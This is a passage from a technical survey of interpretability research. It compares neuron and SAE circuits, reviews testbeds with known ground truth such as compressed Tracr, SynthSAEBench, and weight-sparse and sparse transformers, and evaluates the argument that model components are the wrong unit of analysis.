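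These results are good evidence against the claim that circuits of neurons must be much larger than circuits of SAE latents. They also make the earlier figure of 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M less persuasive, although the model and attribution method also differ. However, the SAEs in the comparison came from existing collections, so better dictionaries might produce smaller circuits. If two circuits made of different units are equally faithful, faithfulness can't show which unit the model uses.

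The results also provide little evidence about whether functions share neurons. A small circuit shows that a function isn't spread over many neurons, but each neuron in the circuit may still serve other functions, as neuron 1 did in the superposed layer. To find out, Arora and colleagues would have to check whether intervening on the 200 neurons harms performance on other tasks.

A second experiment looked at what individual neurons do when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could first work out that the state is Texas and then recall Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups that earlier researchers had used cross-layer transcoders to find in another model. Changing a group's activations altered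 the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

The tidy groups are less surprising given the selection by hand, and the researchers had also excluded 12 neurons from all their circuits. A more systematic test rescaled the activation of one neuron from the "say a capital" group. On a majority of 50 similar questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The neuron clearly matters for naming capitals, but we can't tell from these questions what else it does.

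## Testbeds with shared components, and models trained to keep functions apart

When researchers find that 200 neurons account for a language model's behaviour, they have no known correct answer to check the result against. InterpBench provides correct answers for its models, but those models have too few features to need superposition. Some researchers address this gap by making functions share components in networks whose workings they already know. Others train language models under constraints that discourage sharing, to make it easier to see what each unit does.

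### Compressing a compiled model

Tracr reserves a separate part of the residual stream for each variable. Lindner and colleagues made the variables share space by adding a matrix W that compresses the stream from D dimensions to a smaller number, d. Every component writes to the compressed stream through W and reads from it through Wᵀ. They froze all the other weights and trained only W, minimizing the average of

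loss(f(x), f̂(x)) + Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x) − ĥᵢ(x)‖²

where f and f̂ are the outputs of the original and compressed models, and hᵢ and ĥᵢ are their outputs at layer i. The first term preserves the model's answers and the second preserves its intermediate results.

The residual stream of the frac_prevs model could shrink from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of performance. Lindner and colleagues examined a version with 8 in more detail. The variables that the program needs, such as is_x and frac_prevs, mostly had their own dimensions. The compressed model had dropped the inputs that identify the tokens "a", "b" and "c", since the program only checks whether a token is "x". The variables for a token's position had overlapping directions, which does little harm because a token has only one position. The compression therefore came partly from superposition and partly from discarding information the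 program never uses.

After compression, the sorting model still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original was only about 0.8 (1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction). Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable for each token's target position. The compiled model uses one dimension per position, so the third of five positions is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), while the compressed model seems to use a single number. If so, the answer key describes the variable in a form the compressed model no longer uses, and a method that correctly found the number could lose points.

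Compression also adds sharing only in the residual stream. Each head and MLP block keeps the operations the compiler assigned to it, so a compressed model can't be used to test how a method handles a component with two unrelated functions.

### Several circuits through one MLP block

In 2024, two researchers used strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) to build models in which several tasks share an MLP block. They began with four small tasks: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether a string has more opening than closing brackets, removing repeated neighbours, and removing every token that has appeared before. They divided each task into steps that a head or an MLP block could perform, and trained a separate model on each task to check that this division worked. They then trained single models on several tasks at once.

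Each input begins with a token that identifies its task, and one head is assigned to read it. This complicates interchange interventions. If the base input is a string of brackets and the source is a string of letters, swapping only the task token would require the model to treat brackets as letters, and the program has no correct answer for that. The solution was to replace any token that doesn't belong to the new task with a random one that does.

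As in the later InterpBench models, they swapped random groups of unused components together so that these couldn't learn to cover for each other.

The answer key for such a model still lists which head or block performs each step, and an MLP block can now appear in the circuits of several tasks. But the researchers kept the heads separate, and they didn't have time to check whether any neurons had become polysemantic. They could have forced the tasks to use the same neurons, but they wanted sharing to arise from training, and it may not have. An MLP block has many neurons, so training could give each task its own group. SIIT swaps only whole blocks, so it doesn't favor either shared neurons or separate groups. With only a few tasks, each active on a large share of inputs, there is also little of the sparsity that encouraged superposition in toy models.

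The researchers hoped that others would test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on these models, but they saw that a negative result would be hard to interpret. If an SAE doesn't find the planted steps, the SAE may have failed, or SIIT may not have produced the features that the builders expected.

Ablating the neurons one at a time on every task would help settle the question. If no neuron mattered for more than one task, the block would probably have kept the tasks apart, and an SAE that mixed them would be wrong. If many neurons mattered for several tasks, a supervised method such as distributed alignment search (DAS) would be worth trying next. If DAS found a direction for a planted step and the SAE did not, the SAE would more likely have missed it, unless the direction worked only through a dormant pathway. If both failed, the step might have no linear direction, even though the block as a whole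 still performed it.

The problem is easier when the builders know the circuit in more detail. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small network that computes Boolean functions in a known way. Cross-layer transcoders reproduced the network's behaviour, but comparison with the known circuit shows that they could misrepresent a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits. This can happen because a latent in an early layer can write directly to the output of a later one. For example, if one layer computes "x and y" and the next combines the result with z, a latent that reads x, y and z in the first layer could supply the final answer and skip the intermediate step.

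### Known features without a circuit

Another way to avoid the problem is to generate the activations directly instead of training a network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, defined 16,384 features, each with a known direction in a space of 768 dimensions. An activation is

a = b + Σᵢ cᵢ dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero if it is inactive), and b is a fixed offset. An average of 34 features are active at a time. The closest other direction to a feature has an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 with it, ignoring sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap to a similar degree in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

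The features are more like those of a language model than the independent ones in earlier tests. Some are active hundreds of times more often than others, and some tend to occur together. Two-thirds of them form 128 trees, where each feature has up to four more specific ones below it. A feature below another can be active only if its parent is, as with "golden retriever" and "dog", and two features with the same parent can't be active at once.

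Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents each. They treated each latent as a detector for the feature whose direction it matched best, and computed an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The best kind, Matryoshka SAEs, reached about 0.88. These SAEs are trained to reconstruct the activations several times using successively larger parts of the dictionary, which encourages them to learn general features first. Linear probes, which need labelled examples, averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

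The SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, so mixing several features in one latent could reduce their reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect an SAE for a language model to be too small as well. Their results show that an SAE can fail even when every feature is a linear direction. It would be interesting to know how much of the gap to the probes an SAE with more latents would close.

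Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions but were among the worst at finding features. They choose latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before choosing the next. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which increased the overlap between features, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well.

A small example suggests why. Suppose a feature points at 30 degrees in a plane, and the dictionary has latents only at 0 and 60 degrees. The first step uses the latent at 0 degrees, with strength 0.87, and leaves an error of length 0.5. The second step uses the latent at 60 degrees and reduces the error to 0.25. Together they explain 94 per cent of the feature's squared length, although neither latent represents the feature. If the latents had been nearly orthogonal to the feature, as they would be in a space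 with many dimensions, they would have explained little of it.

SynthSAEBench has no heads, neurons or computation, so it can't test whether a method finds a circuit. It also assumes that features are linear, so it can't test whether they are linear in a language model.

### Using known features to test the tests

Researchers usually judge SAEs on language models by indirect measures, because they don't know the true features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked whether three of these measures favour SAEs that recover more of the features in SynthSAEBench.

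- **Sparse probing** trains a probe on a few latents to detect a concept.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** deletes the latents that matter most for detecting one class. It then compares the damage to that class's probe with the damage to the probes for related classes.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a biased probe, for example one that learned to recognise doctors from data in which every doctor was a man. It deletes the latents most closely associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

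To measure recovery, Chanin matched each latent to a different feature and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. The table shows the rank correlation between this average and each measure across the 35 SAEs. For sparse probing, the concepts are combinations of two or three features, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098".

| Measure | Latents used or deleted | Correlation with feature recovery |
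|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 / 4 / 16 | 0.48 / 0.68 / 0.87 |
| TPP | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / 0.46 / 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 / 100 / 500 | 0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |

Sparse probing is the most trustworthy of the three, though it distinguishes poorly between good SAEs. On single features, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 with 16 latents, while their average cosine similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

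A localization study needs a check for collateral damage, and TPP is close to that check, so its failure at the usual setting of 10 latents is disappointing. Its better results with more latents are also hard to trust, because it correlated with recovery even more strongly when Chanin applied it to features so rare that the SAEs were not expected to learn them.

SCR did worse still when Chanin tested it on a perfect SAE, built from the true directions and strengths of the 4,096 most common features. With 10 latents deleted, SCR ranked this SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. SCR's results also varied widely when he changed the synthetic data. The problems also appeared on a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, where both TPP and SCR with 500 latents gave SAEs lower scores as their training progressed.

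RAVEL and automated descriptions need real text, so Chanin couldn't compare them with the known features. The experiments in which partly random SAEs did well relied on both, and it is still unclear how well either measures the recovery of true features.

### Too few neurons for the functions

Researchers can get sharing in the computation itself by giving a network more functions than neurons. Braun and colleagues used 50 neurons and 100 functions, but the advantage of sharing in their network turned out to depend on a mixture of the inputs that was in the targets by accident.

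Even a small mixture can make sharing worthwhile. Suppose a network has one ReLU neuron, no biases and two inputs, only one of which is active at a time, with value 1 or −1. Without a mixture, the targets are ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂). If the neuron computes ReLU(x₁) and ignores x₂, the squared error over the four possible inputs adds up to 1. If the neuron instead computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and sends half its activation to each output, the total is also 1, so sharing has no advantage.

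Now suppose a tenth of x₂ is accidentally added to the first target and a tenth of x₁ to the second. With the best output weights, the total error is 1.03 for the dedicated neuron and 0.83 for the shared one. The shared neuron does better because an active input was already raising both of its outputs and now raises both targets too. Someone who didn't know about the mixture might conclude that the network had found a clever way to compute two functions with one neuron.

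In the version that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained with a heavier penalty on large errors, functions share neurons even without the mixture, so it is closer to what researchers may find when they apply a localization method to a language model. The inputs and the function of each output are known exactly. But training determined which neurons compute each function, so the researchers had to find them by experiment, as they would in any trained network. An answer key for this version would also need a cut-off for how much a neuron must contribute to a function to count as part of it.

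### Removing most of the connections

Researchers can also change the model to suit the unit they want to study. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from OpenAI in 2025, describes language models in which most weights are zero. If a neuron can read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, the model can't as easily spread a concept over many dimensions or use one neuron for many purposes.

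The researchers trained these transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They started with every weight in use and gradually reduced the share of nonzero weights to a target, about 1 in 1,000 for the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero in most places inside the model.

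To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did well when they mean-ablated everything else. The nodes of these circuits are much smaller than whole heads and include single neurons, single dimensions inside a head, and single places where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. At a given level of accuracy, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

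The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP block detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The main parts of this circuit have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher could plausibly trace all of them.

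A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, much as frac_prevs does for "x", and compares the average with a threshold. The researchers predicted that this method would fail on long lists. Two open brackets among 5 tokens give an average of 0.4, but two among 20 give 0.1, which is less than the 0.2 from a single bracket among 5. The full model did often close long nested lists with too few brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, although this doesn't prove that they use the same circuit.

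A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of similar ability, and the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Removing more weights from a model of fixed size makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both. The researchers don't expect to train the most capable models this way.

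They also tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one by training linear maps, called bridges, between their activations. They changed the "quote type" signal in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which sharply raised the probability that it would close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar experiment with colons at the end of a line had a smaller effect. If bridges work more generally, researchers could use a sparse model as approximate ground truth for how an ordinary one works.

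Weight sparsity doesn't eliminate sharing. For the more complex tasks, the researchers found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though this happened much less than in ordinary models. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful, or that their models were too narrow to avoid it.

### Whether the small circuits are real

Researchers don't plant a circuit in a weight-sparse model. They can be certain that a node doesn't directly affect another if the weight between them is zero. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the zero weights also ensure that the model has no interference weights, the unintended connections that make it hard to read a circuit from the weights of an ordinary model. But many possible circuits remain, and researchers have to find the right one by pruning.

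In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. He confirmed that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits, although the difference was small on one of his three tasks. He also found several signs that pruning can produce a circuit that the model doesn't use.

The clearest example involves a nonsense task. In the original task, the model reads a phrase such as "when leo ran to the beach," and continues with "he" or "she" to match the name. Drori changed the correct continuations to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. The model had no reason to have learned this, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The original task needed only about 10 nodes, so circuit size helps somewhat to distinguish the two tasks. Still, 30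 nodes is small enough that someone who didn't know the task was nonsense might have accepted the circuit.

Pruning can also change what a node does. In one pruned circuit, a node detected questions and lowered the probability of a question mark, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't depend on whether the sentence was a question. In another pruned circuit, a head attended equally to every token, but in the full model it attended mainly to the name.

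Another experiment used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned the model using only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can do well on these by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, but this rule fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81 per cent of same-gender sentences, so it couldn't have been relying on the rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required accuracy, and many of their circuits got almost every same-gender sentence wrong.

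The rescaling that also contributes to self-repair may be part of the explanation. When most of the nodes are removed, it enlarges what remains, so a few nodes that contributed little to the answer in the full model can determine it in the pruned one. When Drori kept the normalization at its original scale, the circuits became much larger. They also generalized better in one model but worse in another, so rescaling can't be the whole explanation.

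Drori replaced deleted activations with zero, while the OpenAI researchers used averages. He thinks averages might have given him more faithful circuits. The OpenAI team also showed that deleting a circuit from the full model ruins the model's performance on the task, and some of its circuits correctly predicted new errors. The evidence for the quotation-mark and bracket circuits is therefore stronger than their size alone would provide. Drori blames the pruning method, not weight-sparse training. In a discussion of his post, another researcher proposed letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate, so that a circuit can't depend on one lucky combination.

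Studying weights one at a time is another way to reduce the dependence on pruned circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

### Letting only a few neurons be active

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Their main model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 with the largest activations can contribute on any token. The block's output is therefore a sum of at most 8 known vectors, one for each active neuron.

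The neurons were much easier to describe than those of an ordinary model. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 random neurons, then used the description to decide which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. It was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for an ordinary model whose own predictions were equally good, and 50 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy was 67 per cent for an ordinary model with the same number of neurons, so most of the improvement comes from limiting how many neurons are active.

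On 14 of 15 prompts, Korznikov and colleagues reproduced at least 95 per cent of the model's probability for its prediction with no more than 50 neurons. The median circuit had 12 neurons. They zero-ablated the other neurons, so Drori's criticism could apply here too. For example, ablating all 11 neurons of the circuit in their main illustration still left the correct word with a fifth of its original probability.

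The cost in ability is smaller than for weight-sparse models, at least at this scale. An ordinary model needed only one-eighth as many neurons to predict the stories equally well. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that the prediction error was roughly proportional to

M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons relative to the width of the stream and K is the number allowed to be active. By this formula, a model can go from 64 active neurons to 8 without losing accuracy if it has about 2.3 times as many neurons in total. It is uncertain whether this would hold for larger models or more varied text.

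Korznikov and colleagues used the model to compare two methods for finding features, an SAE and a transcoder. They trained both on the middle MLP block with the correct number of latents. For each neuron, they found the latent whose output direction was most similar to the vector the neuron writes. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. For comparison, the best match among 8,192 random directions in this space would have a similarity of roughly 0.24. The transcoder has an advantage because it receives the block's input, which determines which neurons are active, while the SAE has to infer this from the sum of the neurons' outputs.

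They also trained an ordinary MLP block to imitate the sparse one, and found that each of its neurons combined about 150 sparse neurons. This is a promising way to build a testbed with polysemantic neurons from a model of real language, because the sparse neurons provide a reference for what the ordinary ones combine.

The reference is reliable only if each sparse neuron has one function. The weights are known exactly, but the neurons' meanings come from descriptions. A function could be spread over several of the 8 active neurons, and the design does not limit the attention heads in the same way.

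### Choosing where a network learns

In sparse models, training determines which unit gets which function. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the trainer some control over this. The trainer labels some of the data and assigns each label to a region of the network. The whole network is still used for every prediction, but the error on a labelled example changes only the weights in the assigned region.

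Suppose two regions contribute u and v to an output, and the correct output on some example is 1. If u and v both start at zero, ordinary training typically raises each to 0.5, which spreads the function over both regions. If the trainer assigns the example to the first region, only u can change, and it rises to 1. Deleting the first region then removes the function completely.

But the method doesn't guarantee this result. The second region might already produce 0.4 on the same example because it has learned something similar from other data. The first region then needs to supply only 0.6, and deleting it would leave 40 per cent of the output. SIIT would penalize this arrangement because it tests the effect of swapping a component. Gradient routing controls only where learning takes place, so researchers still need to ablate the region to see what it does. It probably also makes the network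 somewhat less capable, since each kind of labelled data can train only part of it.

### What each testbed provides

The table compares these approaches with Tracr and InterpBench. "Sharing" and "spreading" refer to heads, neurons and MLP blocks unless the entry says otherwise.

| Models | Sharing | Spreading | Known circuit | Known features | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr | Only where parallel operations share a layer | Only for a few operations | Yes | Yes | None |
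| Compressed Tracr | As in Tracr, plus overlap in the stream | As in Tracr | In doubt for some programs | In doubt for some programs | Only the compression matrix |
| InterpBench | None between tasks | Discouraged between components | Yes, for whole heads, blocks or layers | No | On small tasks, with SIIT |
| Multi-task SIIT | MLP blocks; unknown for neurons | Discouraged between components | Yes, for whole heads and blocks | No | On small tasks, with SIIT |
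| SynthSAEBench | Coordinates share features | Features span many coordinates | No circuit exists | Yes | No network to train |
| 50 neurons for 100 functions | Yes, with a suitable objective | Yes, with a suitable objective | Found only by experiment | Inputs and outputs only | Ordinary, on an artificial task |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Reduced | Reduced | Only the absence of connections | No | On code, with most weights set to zero |
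| Sparse Transformer | Reduced for neurons | At most 8 active neurons per block | Found only by experiment | Vectors known, meanings inferred | On stories, with few active neurons |
| Gradient routing | Discouraged between regions | Discouraged between regions | Only the intended region | No | With restricted updates |

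## The argument that components are the wrong unit

None of these testbeds combines a fully known circuit with the sharing and spreading that researchers find in language models. Some might conclude that heads, neurons and layers are simply the wrong things to look for. The argument for that view goes as follows:

1. A unit of analysis should match the functions that a model performs.
2. In trained models, components do not match functions one to one.
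3. Some other unit, such as a direction or a dictionary feature, matches them better.
4. So component-level localization is the wrong analysis for such models, and success on testbeds without sharing is no evidence for it.

### Premise 1: does a unit have to match functions?

How much the match matters depends on the researcher's goal. To change a fact that a model has learned, for example, a researcher only needs a place where an edit works, and that place has little to do with where the fact seems to be stored.

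Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by causal tracing. They added noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", which lowered the probability of the right answer. They then restored the original activations of five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back,

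(p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

so if noise lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring the blocks raises it to 0.5, the effect is one half.

Next, they used ROME, a method that edits one matrix in one MLP block, to make the model give a false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

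This may be partly because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Scores varied more, but tracing was hardly more useful. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5 per cent of the variance, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

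They conclude that tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, which is a different question from where an edit can change the answer. A layer that doesn't store a fact may still override it, since all layers write to the same residual stream.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with attention heads. Earlier researchers had used probes to find the 16 heads, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model, whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a vector to the outputs of these heads made the model more truthful, and doing the same to 16 random heads had much less effect.

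This is weaker evidence than it looks that the chosen heads represent truthfulness, because a successful edit at a head says little about what the head normally does. When Wang and Veitch then used an optimizer to find the best edit for each set of heads, random heads were often as effective as the chosen ones. The chosen heads did about as well as training without any restriction to particular heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, 5 were as effective on their own, and none of the 5 had scored well with the probe.

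Removing a function is more demanding, because the rest of the model has to keep working. *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for making language models forget, describes an experiment in which changing random regions of the parameters worked as well as changing the regions where the knowledge had been located. However, *LACUNA* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting can be reversed and that current measures don't detect this. Changing a random region may therefore hide knowledge without deleting it. *LACUNA* is a testbed whose builders know which parameters encode the knowledge, so it could help distinguish hiding from deletion.

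*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) gives more direct support for premise 1. Its experiments kept the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. With all three algorithms, models with more disentangled representations could forget the target knowledge with less damage to their other knowledge. The sharing of components between functions therefore matters when removing knowledge, even if a researcher can ignore it when changing a single answer. It also matters for explanation, since a description of a component is incomplete if it omits some of the component's functions.

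### Premise 2: how large is a component?

Studies of trained models have found many shared neurons and heads, and functions spread over several heads. But the mismatch between components and functions depends on how large the components are. In the rotated layer from an earlier section, each of two neurons carried half of function A and half of function B. Neither neuron is a good unit for A. The whole layer is a good unit in the sense that it contains all of A, but it also contains all of B.

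This trade-off applies whenever a researcher merges components into a larger one. Each function is then spread over the same number of components or fewer, but the merged component has at least as many functions as any of its parts. In the extreme case, the whole model is a single component that contains every function. A researcher who wants to know whether the model needs A could work with the whole layer, but someone who wants to delete A and keep B could not.

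Whether a circuit seems to work can also depend on whether it is defined by its components or by its connections. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to find circuits for a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with D. They tested each circuit first with only the connections ACDC had selected, and then with every outgoing connection from the components where those connections start. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test.

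Another objection to premise 2 is that a component with many functions may have only one on the task being studied. If the researcher wants to explain only that task, the other functions may not matter. However, studying a single task may not reveal what the component does even on that task.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tests Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions about capitals, each with two cities to choose from. Zero-ablating 12 selected neurons reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong options by 27 per cent, while ablating random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also mattered for rephrased questions and for ten new ones, but this does not establish that they recall capitals.

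But replacing their activations with values from other capital questions hardly changed the margin, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The model relies on the signal from these neurons, but there is no evidence that the signal helps it distinguish Paris from Stockholm. To find out what the neurons do, Yavuz would need inputs on which their activations vary, probably from outside this task.

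Premise 2 is therefore well supported for neurons and heads on ordinary text, at least in the smaller models that researchers have studied most. It can be false for larger components or narrower sets of inputs.

### Premise 3: is any unit uniquely right?

Premise 3 assumes that researchers can tell which unit matches a model's functions. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively for circuits. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

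They tried every way of deleting parts of this network and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations in which its neurons acted as logic gates. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could carry out the steps. They found 159 alignments that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm.

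A smaller example shows how one circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and two neurons have activations 2A + B and A + 2B. Later neurons add the two activations and divide by 3 to get s, and the output is ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1).

| A | B | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

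If we count an activation of at least 1 as true, neuron 1 computes "A or B". With a cut-off of 3 it computes "A and B", and with a cut-off of 2 it tracks A, meaning it is true exactly when A is. Neuron 2 can likewise compute "A or B", compute "A and B" or track B. We can explain the output by saying that neuron 1 computes "or" and neuron 2 computes "and", or the reverse, or that neuron 1 tracks A and neuron 2 tracks B. All three explanations fit every row of the table.

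Interventions can rule them out. If neuron 1 computes "A or B", replacing its activation on (0, 1) with its activation on (1, 1) shouldn't change the output, because "A or B" is true for both. But the replacement changes s to 5/3 and lowers the output from 1 to 1/3. Other swaps rule out the other two explanations. Each neuron supplies part of a sum, an explanation we hadn't included because we had considered only logic gates.

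Some of the interpretations that Méloux and colleagues counted may have the same weakness. Many of the 85 circuits may differ only in connections that hardly matter, since the count wasn't restricted to the smallest circuits. But the 159 alignments had passed interchange interventions, so these objections don't remove the problem.

Interventions can sometimes settle which components belong in an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows this for an OR gate, where either node alone passes a faithfulness test. But when the input is false, setting either node to true makes the output true, so both nodes must belong in the explanation.

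The number of explanations also depends on the network's size and how many tasks it learns. The median network had 38 circuit interpretations with two neurons per hidden layer and about 910,000 with five. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number fell as they added gates, at least up to four. A language model has many more tasks, so perhaps fewer explanations would fit everything it does. But it is also much larger, which could have the opposite effect, and nobody can count its explanations in the same way.

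### Several circuits in one language model

Researchers have found alternative circuits in language models too. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 repeatedly for circuits that perform indirect object identification (IOI), penalizing each search for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared only 96. Each chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use.

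But a circuit that works in isolation isn't necessarily one the model uses. Their smallest circuit has only three connections, running from the input through the first MLP block to one attention head in layer 10 and then to the output. It chooses the right name 86.7 per cent of the time. The original study of IOI found that this head lowers the probability of the names it attends to. In the small circuit, nothing reaches the inputs that set the head's attention weights, so it presumably attends equally to every token. The repeated name then gets twice as much attention as the other name, so the head lowers the repeated name's probability more. This would be enough to favour the right answer, but in the full model the head's attention isn't uniform.

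The circuits also overlapped more when they had to reproduce more of the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues ran another method, Edge Pruning, several times with different random starting points. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6 per cent of their combined connections when the circuits only had to pick the right name, and 34 per cent when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Some of the apparent freedom to choose between circuits therefore comes from testing them on too little of the model's behaviour.

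Another possibility is that the alternatives are parts of one mechanism. In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the first step often made the model answer "France". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question in three models. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preferred answer, two non-overlapping subsets could each change it. These 17 included 13 of the 15 cases where the original margin was below 4, but only 4 of the 13 others.

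An effect spread evenly across the neurons would produce the same pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons can change the answer, so the group contains three separate subsets that can each do so. If the margin is 7.5, changing the answer takes eight neurons, and any two subsets of eight must overlap. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases. The measured effects were roughly additive, which fits this explanation, although Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results.

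Circuits that look different may perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for their copying task from five Pythia models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits differed, but connections found with only one kind of token also helped with other kinds. A core set of connections, found with most kinds of token, recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model.

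These results don't show that alternative circuits are always equivalent. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices researchers make in their analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

### What this means for units and answer keys

Chen and colleagues object that testbeds such as Tracr and InterpBench assume a single correct mechanism, so a method that found a different but equally good circuit would lose points. This is less of a problem for InterpBench than it would be for an ordinary model, because strict training leaves most components outside the intended circuit with little influence on the answer. Few of those components could contribute much to an alternative circuit.

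The InterpBench key is closest to unique for whole heads and MLP blocks, because strict training doesn't determine what happens inside them. Even where the key is correct at that level, other descriptions of the network can also be correct.

For ordinary models, Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept several explanations if these predict the model's behaviour or help to control it. Premise 3 would then become the weaker claim that another unit works better for a particular purpose. Experiments can test this claim. In most of the MIB comparisons, subspaces found by distributed alignment search (DAS) did better than single coordinates at swapping variables. But circuits of neurons can be as small and faithful as circuits of sparse autoencoder latents. The best unit may depend on the purpose, and a unit can be clearly bad even if no single unit is best.

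### Premise 4: is component-level localization the wrong analysis?

Component-level localization can be a useful first step even if another unit matches functions better. DAS, for instance, requires a location to search, and in the MIB experiment on IOI it searched inside four heads that researchers had already located. Calling component-level work the "wrong analysis" is therefore too strong, because a finer method can build on it.

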